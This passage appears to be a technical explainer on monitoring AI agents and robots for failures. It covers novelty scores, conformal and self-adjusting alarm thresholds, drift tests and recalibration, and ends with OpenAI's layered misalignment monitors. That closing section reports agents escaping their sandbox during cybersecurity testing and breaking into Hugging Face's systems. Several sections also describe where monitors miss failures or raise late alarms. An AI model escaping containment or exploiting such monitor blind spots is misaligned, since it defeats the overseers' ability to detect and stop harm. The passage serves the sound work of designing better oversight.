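Using several scores together should catch more novel inputs if the scores fail on different ones. Combining a distance with softmax probability helped some of the networks that Li and colleagues tested, but did not clearly help on most collections. The network computes its logits from the same features that the distance uses, so if it gives dogs and cats the same features, neither score can tell them apart.

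Training an ensemble on more normal data can also make it worse at detecting novelty. Copies of a network disagree partly because their training data are limited, so more normal data makes them agree, even about inputs that none of them has seen. Li and colleagues observed this decline in an experiment that varied only the network's last layer, so the result is weaker evidence about ensembles whose members learn different features. Dietterich and Guyer argue that ensembles need this kind of variety to improve detection substantially.

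Signals from different sources are more promising. The robot monitor STAC and a video model, for example, detected more failures together than either did alone, but they also raised more false alarms. If two independent monitors each flag 5% of normal episodes, together they flag 9.75%. Keeping the total at 5% means limiting each monitor to about 2.5%, which makes both miss more failures.

Several different signals can all miss the same case. The question about Karpathy and the form of the answer were both ordinary, so checks on the input and on the model's behaviour would probably both have missed the error. Looking up the paper's authors would have caught it.

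## Whether novelty predicts failure

A score that detects novelty perfectly may still predict failure poorly. Suppose a monitor flags every novel run and no familiar one. The number of failures it catches then depends on how often the agent fails on each kind of run. The counts in this table are invented.

| | Success | Failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Novel | 60 | 40 | 100 |

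Novel runs fail eight times as often as familiar ones here, so novelty is a strong warning sign. But the monitor catches only 40 of the 85 failures (47%), because most runs are familiar and some of those fail too. It also halts 60 of the 915 runs that would have succeeded (6.6%). Its AUROC is 1 for detecting novelty but only about 0.70 for predicting failure.

If the agent improves so that only 10 of the 100 novel runs fail, the monitor catches 18% of failures, and 90% of its alarms are false. Developers of general-purpose robots are trying to make agents better at handling new conditions, and that improvement therefore makes a novelty detector a worse predictor of failure.

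Real robot policies show a similar pattern. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* reports one type of policy's success rates in simulation, normally and when the camera moved up 10 centimetres partway through the run. The table applies those rates to the same mix of 900 familiar and 100 novel runs.

| Task | Ordinary runs that fail | Runs with a moved camera that fail | Failures a perfect novelty detector would catch | Successes it would halt |
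|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a can in a bin | 2% | 16% | 47% | 8.7% |
| Passing a hammer between two arms | 15% | 37% | 22% | 7.6% |
| Assembling a frame | 23% | 47% | 19% | 7.1% |

Flagging runs by novelty catches more failures than flagging 10% of runs at random, which would catch 10% of failures, but it misses more than half the failures on every task.

### Detecting novelty or detecting errors

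Guérin and colleagues argue that a monitor should detect the model's errors, whether or not the input is unusual. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs it gets right,

D = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

where f(x) is the model's answer and Ω(x) is the correct one. A perfect monitor rejects everything outside D. Under this definition, nobody has to decide how bright a photograph must be to count as out-of-distribution. The scope also belongs to a particular model, so two networks trained on the same data may need different monitors.

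One study tested how much the difference between novelty and error matters by simulating a perfect novelty detector, which always knew whether an image was familiar or unusual. The study used two networks and 27 sets of unusual images. When the unusual images showed objects outside the known classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases, because the networks also misclassified familiar images. It missed more when the images were blurred, brightened, pixelated or altered by an attacker, and it rejected many that the network had classified correctly.

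The 7% figure depends on the share of novel images in the test. Suppose a network classifies 93.7% of familiar images correctly, as one of the tested networks did, and gets every novel image wrong. If half of 10,000 images are novel, a perfect novelty detector catches 5,000 of 5,315 errors, or 94%. If a tenth are novel, it catches 1,000 of 1,567, or 64%. Many agents are probably closer to the second case.

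Novelty tests can also lead a developer to choose the wrong monitor. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors and got different rankings for detecting novelty and for detecting errors. Their definition of what a monitor should catch also suggests a simple improvement, which is to exclude misclassified training examples from the monitor's record of normal inputs. One network had misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. For one type of monitor, excluding such examples raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with little increase in false alarms. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a later study of how to set thresholds, uses the same definition.

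This dispute is mainly about how to evaluate monitors. Guérin and colleagues still consider novelty scores usable, but want developers to choose among them by how many errors each one catches. Counting those errors requires knowing the correct answers, which is easy with benchmark photographs. But developers have no labelled errors for conditions nobody foresaw, so they can't measure how many a monitor would catch.

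Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) argue in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that many errors do no damage, so monitors should use information from the whole system to estimate how an error will affect the robot's decisions. A delivery drone that fails to detect an unfamiliar breed of bird far away will probably fly on safely, but it may crash if it misses a nearby tree. A single missed detection may also be harmless even when several in a row would cause a collision. This is a position paper without experiments, and it treats building such monitors as an open problem.

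Recent robot studies often avoid the problem by judging whole runs. *EqC* (2026) labels a run only by whether the robot completed its task, so flagging an unfamiliar scene does not count as a correct detection if the robot still completes the task.

### When failure causes the novelty

Novelty scores can still detect failures that begin in familiar conditions, because the failure itself can create a novel situation. Many robots learn from demonstrations in which people complete the task. If such a robot drops a hammer, it sees an empty gripper above a fallen hammer, which is rare in the demonstrations.

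FAIL-Detect, the monitor in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, relies on this effect. Its developers tested it on the three simulated tasks above, on a fourth that involved placing a square nut on a peg, and on a real two-armed robot that folded a towel or cleaned up a spill. They compared nine scores, none of which needed examples of failure. Two were baselines from earlier work. One of these, STAC, measures whether successive plans agree, and the other measures the distance to the nearest of 64 clusters of training observations. STAC kept its own fixed threshold. The other eight scores had thresholds that varied during the run and were set to target false alarms on 5% of successful runs.

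The most consistent score, logpZO, uses a network trained to turn ordinary observations into Gaussian noise. Unfamiliar observations produce unusually large values, so the score is the sum of the squared values. Another score, random network distillation (RND), trains one network to match a random network's outputs on successful demonstrations. The two networks' outputs tend to differ more on unfamiliar data, so the score is the difference between them.

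In simulation, logpZO was among the three most accurate scores in 11 of 16 comparisons, RND in 10, STAC in 9 and the cluster distance in 3. On the real robot, logpZO still did best, but the cluster distance did almost as well as RND. STAC was too slow to include in the real-robot tests, taking 1.45 seconds per step compared with about 0.04 for logpZO.

The developers also report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. With the best score for each case, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot, where chance is 50%. Those figures are optimistic because an operator has to choose a score before knowing which will do best.

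Alarm times depended heavily on the threshold. On the nut task, successful runs took 151 steps on average, but STAC's average alarm time was 352 steps. With a threshold that varied during the run, the average alarm time fell to 119 steps. Both times are measured from the start of the run, so they don't show how long after a failure the alarm came. The averages also appear to include false alarms on successful runs, which can make a monitor look faster than it is.

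FAIL-Detect's main weakness appeared when the real robot's surroundings changed. The developers crumpled the red towel and put a blue spatula beside it, or replaced the white or grey cleaning towel with a green one. One policy still cleaned up the spill in 76% of runs with the green towel. But with thresholds set on ordinary runs, most scores did worse in the changed scenes, and some flagged nearly every success. The paper suggests that these successes were often slow or jerky and should perhaps count as failures. An operator who only wants the spill cleaned up would still consider the alarms false.

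### Learning from failures as well as successes

*SAFE* (2025) covers vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Developers expect these models to attempt tasks they have never seen, so treating every unfamiliar task as a failure would defeat their purpose. The paper's detector, also called SAFE, is a small network that reads the model's internal features, much like an activation probe. It learns from both successful and failed runs.

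The researchers tested SAFE on 18 simulated tasks and 13 tasks on a real robot arm, such as closing a drawer or unfolding a cloth. They collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each real task, and held some tasks out of training to see whether the detector generalised. In ten of the simulated tasks, a run stopped as soon as the robot succeeded, so a detector that only counted steps could have identified every failure. To prevent this, the researchers compared runs of each task at the same length.

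The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing failures from successes.

| Score | Simulation, new tasks | Real robot, training tasks | Real robot, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, simplest version | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| logpZO | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| RND | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Agreement between successive single plans | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
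| Lowest probability of any output token | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.49 |

(The last two scores don't apply to every model, so their simulation averages cover fewer tests.)

On new real tasks, logpZO and RND performed close to chance, although they had been the best scores for FAIL-Detect. *SAFE* attributes this to overfitting to the training tasks. However, the distance, logpZO and RND scores in this table aren't pure novelty scores, because they also used examples of failure and measured whether a run looked more like past failures than past successes. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well these scores would do with only successful examples.

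On new real tasks, SAFE also scored only 0.04 higher than nearest-neighbour distance. Both scores typically varied by more than that when the researchers changed which tasks they held out.

To measure how late alarms came, people watched the failed runs and marked when they would have taken over. SAFE often raised an alarm before that point. With one model in simulation, it flagged 40% of failures after the first step. Such early alarms probably reflect how hard the task or starting scene was, since the robot had done almost nothing yet.

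A detector trained on past failures detects failure directly, but it still becomes less reliable when the task is unfamiliar. Its score fell from 0.87 on training tasks to 0.64 on new ones.

### Combining the two kinds of score

*VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) uses novelty to decide when to predict failure. Its first stage checks whether the starting scene and instruction are unfamiliar. If they are, a second stage estimates the risk of failure from the robot's movements and the model's internal states. The paper tests this on 1,400 simulated runs with changes to the camera, lighting, layout and other conditions, of which 751 succeeded and 649 failed. A perfect novelty detector would have flagged all of these runs, so using it alone to predict failure would have raised a false alarm on more than half of them.

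The first stage detected novelty with an AUROC of 0.945. After 60 of a possible 220 actions, the second stage predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.850. But the second stage checks only runs that the first classifies as novel, so it would miss every failure in a run correctly classified as familiar, and the first stage failed to flag 39% of runs with a changed layout. The 0.850 doesn't reflect these misses, because the team calculated it on all 1,400 changed runs. Both stages use small classifiers, so running both on every input would probably take little compute, although the team would first have to train the second stage on familiar runs.

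*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) runs two checks in parallel, neither of which needs examples of failure. One computes a Mahalanobis distance on the model's internal features, and the other measures whether successive plans agree. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, for one model on two real tasks.

| Task | Mahalanobis distance | Agreement between plans | Alarm if either is high |
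|---|---|---|---|
| Precise work with blocks | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Long task with a drawer | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.68 |

The best signal depended on the task, even for the same model. The combination didn't beat the better signal on either task, but it is useful when an operator can't know in advance which signal will do best.

A monitor trained on failures under changed conditions may learn to recognise the change instead of the failure. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) therefore tests monitors on kinds of visual change absent from their training. *SAFECAST* (2026) reports that adding altered scenes and instructions to SAFE's training and calibration made it more reliable after such changes.

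Even the most accurate monitors can raise alarms late. One monitor in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) caught 99% of failures with false alarms on 3% of successful runs, but its median alarm came 10 steps after the failure began.

### Caution without predicting failure

Defenders of novelty detection can accept all this and still want the agent to stop on unfamiliar inputs, because its test results don't cover them. *Monitizer* (2024) argues that a network's answer to such an input is unreliable "no matter its confidence".

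A new condition can justify halting an agent even when the agent will probably cope. Suppose a needless halt costs $20, a failure costs $5,000, and halting always prevents the failure. Halting is then worthwhile whenever the chance of failure exceeds 20/5,000, or 0.4%. If the agent has passed 1,000 independent tests without a failure, its failure rate in the tested conditions is below about 3/1,000, or 0.3%, with 95% confidence, which is a good reason to let it continue in those conditions. The tests set no such limit for other conditions. In a new condition, an operator who is 99% sure that the agent will cope should still halt it, because a 1% chance of failure costs $50 on average.

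This reason for stopping weakens as evidence about the new condition accumulates. About 750 tests without a failure would lower the limit to 0.4%. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) suggests that detecting novelty can prompt developers to retrain the model and update its safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe to use.

The same reasoning applies to failure detectors. SAFE's results on new tasks suggest that an operator should trust the lack of an alarm less when the task is unfamiliar, which a novelty score can indicate. This supports using a novelty score alongside a failure detector, but it doesn't address the 45 failures in the first table that occurred in familiar conditions.

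### What needless halts cost

The first problem is lost work. In the first table, the monitor raises 100 alarms per 1,000 runs. If a person takes ten minutes to check each one and restart the agent, they will spend almost 17 hours, 10 of them on runs that would have succeeded. A slow stage that separates harmless novelty from danger, like the one on the drone, can save much of this time. The monitor can also ignore brief novelty, as Römer and colleagues do, because recent robot policies can often handle a short unfamiliar stretch.

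False alarms can also lead operators to ignore real ones. If operators dismissed half of the 100 alarms without looking, the monitor would help them catch about 20 of the 85 failures instead of 40. The robot studies above mostly score recorded runs in which nobody had to respond to an alarm, so their detection rates assume that someone acts on every alarm.

Stopping can also be dangerous. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues warn that a drone with limited sensing might make an emergency landing on a busy road. Suppose a drone that encounters an unfamiliar object has a 2% chance of crashing if it flies on and a 5% chance of hitting someone if it makes an emergency landing. If the two accidents are equally serious, forcing a landing makes the flight more dangerous, even though the monitor correctly detected that the object was new. Waymo's stalled cars caused harm in a similar way when they blocked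 an ambulance.

The danger of stopping often depends on when the alarm comes. A household robot can safely decline to pick up an unfamiliar pan, but if the alarm comes while it is carrying the pan full of hot oil, it needs somewhere to put the pan down before it stops. Checking for novelty before the task begins therefore makes a needless halt much safer, but it can't catch problems that appear later.

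## Whether thresholds stay valid as the environment changes

Suppose a monitor's scores for normal runs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 1.645 then raises a false alarm on 5% of normal runs. If the scores for bad runs follow the same curve centred on 3, the monitor catches 91% of them.

If the environment then changes so that every score rises by 1, the false-alarm rate climbs to 26%, which the operator soon notices. If every score falls by 1 instead, the false-alarm rate drops to 0.4% and the detection rate to 64%. With 10 bad runs in every 1,000, the number of alarms falls from about 59 to about 10, and the share of alarms that are real rises from 16% to 61%. The monitor now misses four times as many bad runs, but an operator who looked only at the alarms would think it had improved.

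### What a conformal threshold guarantees

A conformal p-value measures how extreme a new score is compared with stored scores from n normal runs:

p = (1 + number of stored scores at least as high) / (n + 1).

If 3 of 99 stored scores are at least as high as the new one, p is 4/100. The monitor raises an alarm when p is at most α, the false-alarm rate the developer wants, such as 5%.

A normal run triggers an alarm with probability at most α, however the scores are distributed. For example, if α is 5% and the new run is ranked with 99 earlier ones, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 if nothing has changed. The alarm sounds only if it ranks in the top five, which happens 5% of the time. Sinha and colleagues used almost the same quantile rule for their drone.

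The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the runs is equally likely. Independent runs in a stable environment satisfy this, but drift violates it. If scores climb over time, the latest run is more likely than the others to have the highest score. Steps within one run aren't exchangeable either, so it is usually safer to treat each whole run as one data point.

The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets a developer might have collected. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) points out that the p-values for new cases depend on each other because they share the same stored scores. An unlucky calibration set therefore raises the false-alarm rate on every later run. The paper gives stronger guarantees that hold for the particular calibration set a developer has.

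### A threshold that corrects itself

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop the assumption of exchangeability and instead adjust the threshold after every observation. They designed the method for prediction intervals, where an error is an outcome outside the interval. For a monitor, the equivalent error is a false alarm. Let errₜ be 1 if normal run t triggers an alarm and 0 if it doesn't. The monitor raises an alarm when p is at most αₜ, and after each normal run it updates

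αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where γ is a step size. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.005, the step size in their experiments, a false alarm lowers αₜ by 0.00475 and a quiet normal run raises it by 0.00025. It takes 19 quiet runs to undo one false alarm, so αₜ stops drifting only when about one normal run in 20 triggers an alarm.

The long-run guarantee comes from adding up the updates. After T normal runs with F false alarms,

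final α − α₁ = γ(Tα − F).

The left side can't grow without limit. If αₜ falls below 0, the monitor never raises an alarm, so the next update raises αₜ. If αₜ exceeds 1, the monitor always raises an alarm, so the next update lowers it. It therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ, and dividing by Tγ gives

|F/T − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ).

If α₁ is 0.05, the right side is 191/T. After 10,000 normal runs, the false-alarm rate is certain to be within 1.9 percentage points of 5%, however the environment has changed. But after 1,000 runs, the bound allows any rate up to 24%.

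A larger step size tightens the bound. With γ = 0.05, the rate is within 2 points after 1,000 runs. But a single false alarm cuts αₜ from 0.05 to 0.0025, so the monitor raises almost no alarms for the next few runs.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of 12 stocks, with intervals that should contain the outcome 90% of the time. The adaptive version stayed close to 90% on all 12. They highlighted four on which a fixed threshold clearly failed, including Fannie Mae, a mortgage company, in the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive version also stayed close to 90% on vote counts from about 3,000 US counties, ordered by time zone, while the fixed version missed too many outcomes whenever the time zone changed.

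These results concern averages over hundreds of observations. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this kind of guarantee weaker than the usual one because it holds only on average over the stream. The bound doesn't mean that the monitor detects anything, since a device that raised an alarm on every twentieth run regardless of its input would also have a long-run false-alarm rate of 5%.

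### When nobody checks the alarms

The update requires knowing whether each alarm was false. A stock's volatility is public by the end of the day, but an agent's operator may learn that a payment was fraudulent only when the customer complains weeks later. Gibbs and Candès leave delayed feedback as an open problem.

A monitor that treats every alarm as false and adjusts its threshold to flag a constant 5% of runs can miss a gradual fault. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) warns that such a monitor "will tolerate a fault that resembles benign drift". Suppose a fault raises the scores in the opening example by 0.001 per run. After 3,000 runs, the average score is 3, and the original threshold would flag 91% of runs. The adjusted threshold would have risen to about 4.6, keeping the alarm rate at 5% throughout.

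The same paper cites experiments with agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which the monitor treated drift below a certain speed as normal variation. Some fragile agents collapsed before any detector raised an alarm.

*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) applies a self-adjusting threshold to CUSUM, the running total of small deviations. As printed, the formula raises the threshold after every quiet step and lowers it after every alarm, so a monitor that rarely alarms would alarm less and less often. The proof suggests that the intended rule is the reverse, so a developer who copies the formula should check the sign.

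### Betting that nothing has changed

An operator who keeps a fixed threshold needs a way to tell when the stored runs no longer represent normal ones. Running an ordinary statistical test every day doesn't work. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) explains that any test designed for a single use will eventually raise a false alarm if repeated indefinitely, even when nothing has changed. In *Who Drifted* (2026), a rolling z-test, which the paper describes as the industry default, raised false alarms on 75% and 67% of streams without drift in two datasets. A test designed for continuous use did so on about 3%.

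One test designed for continuous use is the conformal test martingale, which works like a gambler betting that the environment has changed. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1. Before each run, she chooses ε from −1, 0 and 1, and when the run's p-value arrives, she multiplies her wealth by

h(p) = 1 + ε(p − 0.5).

If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so h averages 1 and she can't expect to gain. With ε = −1, she gains when p-values are small, meaning that scores are unusually high. A p-value of 0.04 multiplies her wealth by 1.46, and one of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6.

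Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits how often she can get rich by luck:

P(wealth ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c.

To see why, suppose she stops as soon as her wealth reaches c. In a fair game, her expected wealth is still at most 1. If she reaches c with probability q, her expected wealth is at least qc, so q can't exceed 1/c. A monitor that raises an alarm when wealth reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm, however long it runs.

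This test can detect the silent failure in the opening example without any labels. Falling scores produce large p-values, which a gambler with ε = 1 gains from. If she bets this way from the moment every score falls by 1, her wealth reaches 100 after a little over 20 runs at the average growth rate. In practice she doesn't know which way scores will move, so she has to split her wealth between bets, which takes somewhat longer. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) describes this as a choice between sensitivity to particular shifts and coverage of many. It favours betting because a team can change its bets as it learns more about the data.

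No bet of this form multiplies wealth by more than 1.5, so wealth takes at least 12 observations to reach 100. That is acceptable for a stream of runs but too slow for a single run that fails within three steps. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes E-valuator, a method for single runs that can place larger bets because it learns from both failed and successful runs. It divides the probability of seeing the scores so far in a failed run by the probability of seeing them in a successful run, and raises an alarm when the ratio reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a false-alarm rate α of 5%. If each step's score is twice as likely in a failed run as in a successful one, the alarm comes after five steps.

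The paper also describes a less cautious threshold, based on the highest ratio that each held-out successful run reached. It catches more failures, but an unlucky set of held-out runs can push the false-alarm rate above the target.

### Testing for harm instead of change

A test of exchangeability raises an alarm for any change it can detect, including harmless ones. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that an alarm should require evidence that the system has got worse. Their test raises an alarm when

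L > U + tolerance.

L is a lower confidence bound on the system's average error since deployment, and U is an upper confidence bound on its error before deployment. Suppose an agent made errors in 8% of 1,000 test runs. In one of the paper's simulations with 1,000 test cases, uncertainty added about 2.5 percentage points to the bound. The same margin here would make U about 10.5%. With a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm sounds once L exceeds 15.5%, when the operator can be confident that the average error rate since deployment is above that level. The bounds are valid at every step, so the developer can choose in advance the probability of ever raising a false alarm, even if the environment keeps drifting.

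Podkopaev and Ramdas trained an image classifier on clean handwritten digits and tested it on altered ones. Of the alterations they tried, only shifting and distorting the digits along a random direction was consistently harmful, although people would probably find it the least troublesome. In a second experiment, they added three levels of fog to photographs, and only the heaviest was consistently harmful. A novelty score might have flagged all of these images, but their test did not flag changes that the classifier could handle.

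When a monitor averages error over all runs since deployment, a long good record delays the alarm. Suppose an agent's error rate jumps from 5% to 30%, and the limit is 10%. Even with no statistical uncertainty, the average passes the limit only after 250 more runs if the agent had completed 1,000 before the jump, and after 2,500 more if it had completed 10,000. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy: start a new test at every observation, and raise an alarm when any of the tests does. This method no longer bounds the probability of ever raising a false alarm, and guarantees only a minimum average time before the first one.

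Small changes take longest to detect, as with CUSUM. For a related test, *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected delay depends inversely on how much the error rises.

### Adapting to harmless shifts

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) combines betting with a correction for harmless changes in the inputs, which works by reweighting the stored runs. Suppose a company calibrated the monitor for its refund agent on 90 English requests and 10 Portuguese ones, and half its requests now arrive in Portuguese. If each stored Portuguese request counts nine times as much as each English one, the stored runs match the new mix.

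The correction works only if the stored runs cover the new conditions. In this example, each Portuguese request has 5% of the total weight, so a single unusual request could determine where a 5% threshold falls. If requests start arriving in Japanese and no stored runs are in Japanese, weighting can't correct the threshold.

WATCH runs two tests at once. One checks only the inputs, using nearest-neighbour distance. When it detects a change, the system starts estimating weights to correct for it. The main test compares the model's predictions with the true outcomes and raises the alarm. If both tests detect a change, the inputs have probably changed too much for the weights to correct. If only the main test detects one, the likely cause is concept shift, such as a shorter refund period. This diagnosis is tentative, because the input test might be slower to detect a change.

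In a simulated shift in medical-expense data, an ordinary conformal martingale raised needless alarms, while WATCH adapted and raised none. The prediction intervals still contained at least 90% of outcomes, which was the target. With brightened photographs, WATCH raised an alarm for the most severe mixture but not for the two milder ones.

Prinster and colleagues also compared WATCH with Podkopaev and Ramdas's error-tracking method on how many observations each needed to detect a concept shift, under two kinds of false-alarm limit.

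| Data | WATCH, at most 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm | Error tracking, same limit | WATCH, average of 20,000 observations before a false alarm | Error tracking, same limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical expenses | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

Under the stricter limit, WATCH was three to five times as fast. Under the looser one, it was clearly faster only on the superconductor data, although the paper claims a significant advantage in general. The version of error tracking in the last column also needs more computation as the record grows. An ordinary conformal martingale was about as fast as WATCH throughout, so the weights reduce needless alarms but don't speed up detection.

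The guarantee holds only if the estimated weights are correct, so an alarm can also mean that the weights are wrong. The first four versions of the paper omitted an assumption from its main theorem, though Prinster and colleagues say their experiments are unaffected. The corrected theorem lets each observation depend on which values came before it, but not on their order. An agent's steps depend on the order of earlier steps, so a developer can't apply the guarantee step by step within a run.

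### When true outcomes are scarce

Both of these methods need true outcomes, and for an agent that usually means paying someone to check its work. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the number of checks by having a second model judge most cases. A few human labels then correct the second model's bias. In its simplest form, the estimate is

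error = judge's error rate on unlabelled cases + (true error rate − judge's error rate) on labelled cases.

Suppose the judge finds errors in 10% of 1,500 unlabelled runs. On 100 runs that people have also checked, it finds errors in 9%, while people find them in 14%. The judge's rate is 5 percentage points too low on the checked runs, so adding 5 points to the 10% gives an estimate of 15%. This estimate is correct on average even if the judge is poor, and it varies less than an estimate from the human labels alone if the judge is good.

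Zhang and colleagues tested the method with one true label and 15 judged cases at each step. In an image task with increasing noise, the average error passed the limit at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for human labels alone. A method without true labels never raised an alarm. In a second task, a small language model answered questions that became harder at step 200. Its average error passed the limit at step 280, and their method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for human labels alone.

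The improvement is modest. The method cut the delay between the error passing the limit and the alarm by a fifth in the first task and an eighth in the second, but in both tasks it still needed more than 150 further true labels before it raised an alarm. A better judge shortens the delay. In the question-answering task, the alarm came at step 450 with GPT-4.1 as the judge and at step 509 with a three-billion-parameter model. The experiments also allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, which is high for an alarm that takes an agent out of service, and lowering that chance would lengthen the delays.

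A judge can drift too, for example when its provider updates it. *Who Drifted* uses a betting test to distinguish changes in the judge from changes in the system. The test detected 97% of judge changes on one dataset and 83% to 100% on the other. A calibrated version of an older method related to CUSUM kept false alarms low but detected only 8% and 40% of the subtlest changes.

### A monitor moved to another model

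Dubey directly tested what happens to an agent monitor when the agent's model changes. He fitted the monitor to healthy runs of an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B, then used it on an agent based on Llama-3.1-8B with the same tasks, tools and introduced faults.

| Monitor on the Llama agent | AUROC | False alarms on healthy runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to Qwen runs | 0.53 | 75% |
| Fitted to Llama runs | 0.89 | not given |

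No method that adjusts only the threshold could have fixed this. An AUROC of 0.53 is close to chance, so raising the threshold until 5% of healthy runs triggered alarms would probably have left detection close to 5% as well. The monitor needed a new forecast of what normal steps look like.

The monitor also performed at about chance when moved from the Qwen model to a smaller one in the same family. This result is harder to interpret because the monitor's AUROC on the smaller model was only 0.56 even after refitting.

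The scores can also keep their ranking while the threshold becomes useless. Dubey interprets the earlier AFTraj-2K result this way (an AUROC of 0.745, but only 4.8% of failures caught), although many of those runs may have ended too soon for any threshold to help. On ATBench, another outside collection, the AUROC was similar at 0.779, but the monitor caught 31% of unsafe runs. Because the share caught at the threshold can differ this much between deployments with nearly the same AUROC, a developer has to measure both the share caught and the AUROC.

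Fixed checks transferred much better. Dubey's checks of totals and required calls moved unchanged from Qwen to Llama, where they caught all 110 failures and raised no false alarms on 10 healthy runs. These checks don't depend on what normal behaviour looks like, so they can protect an agent while its developer collects runs for a new calibration.

### When to recalibrate, and on whose data

Dubey's results suggest that developers should refit a learned monitor whenever they change the agent's model, tools or sampling temperature (which controls how varied the model's text is), without waiting for a statistical test. Fitting takes seconds, but collecting healthy runs takes longer, and Dubey treats 15 as the minimum. Fifteen runs are too few for a conformal threshold at 5%, because the smallest possible p-value is then 1/16, or 6.25%. The 5% threshold requires at least 19 runs, and a reliable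 false-alarm rate requires hundreds.

If changes are unannounced, a test can indicate when to recalibrate. *FIRCE* (2026), a system for detecting intrusions into computer networks, uses conformal p-values to trigger recalibration or retraining. Detecting a change is enough reason for someone to review recent runs, but stopping the agent requires stronger grounds, such as evidence that errors are rising.

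The new calibration runs should come from the agent as it now operates, and someone should confirm that they are healthy. Using all recent runs is easier, but it can hide the problem that made recalibration necessary. Suppose 100 of the last 1,000 runs were bad, and all of them scored higher than the healthy ones. A threshold at the 95th percentile of all 1,000 scores flags only 50 runs, so it misses half of the bad ones. A threshold at the 95th percentile of the 900 healthy runs catches all 100 bad ones, with 45 false alarms.

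Checking only the runs that raised no alarm would make the new threshold too low, because the old monitor has already removed the highest-scoring healthy runs from that group. A random sample of all runs avoids this bias and also reveals failures that the old monitor missed.

Updates to an agent can shift the baseline even if its users and their requests stay the same. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the model, the search system that supplies it with documents, its tools, user feedback and its refusal policy as possible sources of drift. If a developer tells a refund agent to reread the company's policy before every decision, each run gains a step and novelty scores may rise, although the agent has become more careful. If an update instead makes the agent's wording more uniform, scores may fall, and the monitor may stop raising alerts, as in the opening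 example.

An agent that keeps notes from earlier tasks is harder to handle, because its behaviour can change a little after every run and no release date marks the change. Rerunning a fixed set of tasks every week, with the same simulated tool results, can separate the agent's own drift from changes in the environment. If the scores on those tasks change, the agent has changed; if only the scores on live work change, the cause is probably in the requests or the tools. Someone still has to read a few of the changed runs before accepting them as the new normal, because an agent that gradually learned a bad habit would also show a steady shift in scores.

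## What layered monitoring has caught in AI laboratories

AI laboratories now run layered monitors on their own agents. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes a system designed to let people "intervene before incidents escalate". OpenAI had expanded the system after an incident in July, when its agents escaped their sandbox (the isolated environment meant to contain them) during cybersecurity testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI had not switched on its misalignment monitors for that testing.

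### OpenAI's four layers

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised* describes how the layers divide the work.

| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| 0. Activation probes | Screen the model's internal states, accepting some false alarms in order to miss less |
| 1. Reviewer model | Reads the agent's recent conversation, written reasoning and tool use |
| 2. Investigating agent | Reconstructs the case from the agent's transcripts, and can run code in isolation to check evidence |
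| 3. Automated investigation | For sensitive work, compares the transcripts with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person |

The probes look for patterns that OpenAI already considers worrying, and the later layers are slow reviews. None of the layers measures novelty. According to Diario TI, OpenAI is still evaluating whether the probes can detect unknown kinds of misalignment, so it also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes don't flag.

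If a problem that the probes miss appears in only one piece of traffic, the sample has a 5% chance of including it. If it appears in n independent pieces, the chance of including at least one is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 51% for 14 pieces and 90% for 45. The sample is therefore much better at revealing a problem that the probes miss repeatedly than at stopping a single bad action. If the reviewer finds three real problems in the sample, the probes probably missed about 60 in all. OpenAI could instead review the most unusual 5%. That would find more problems if novelty predicts misalignment, but it would no longer show how many the probes miss overall.

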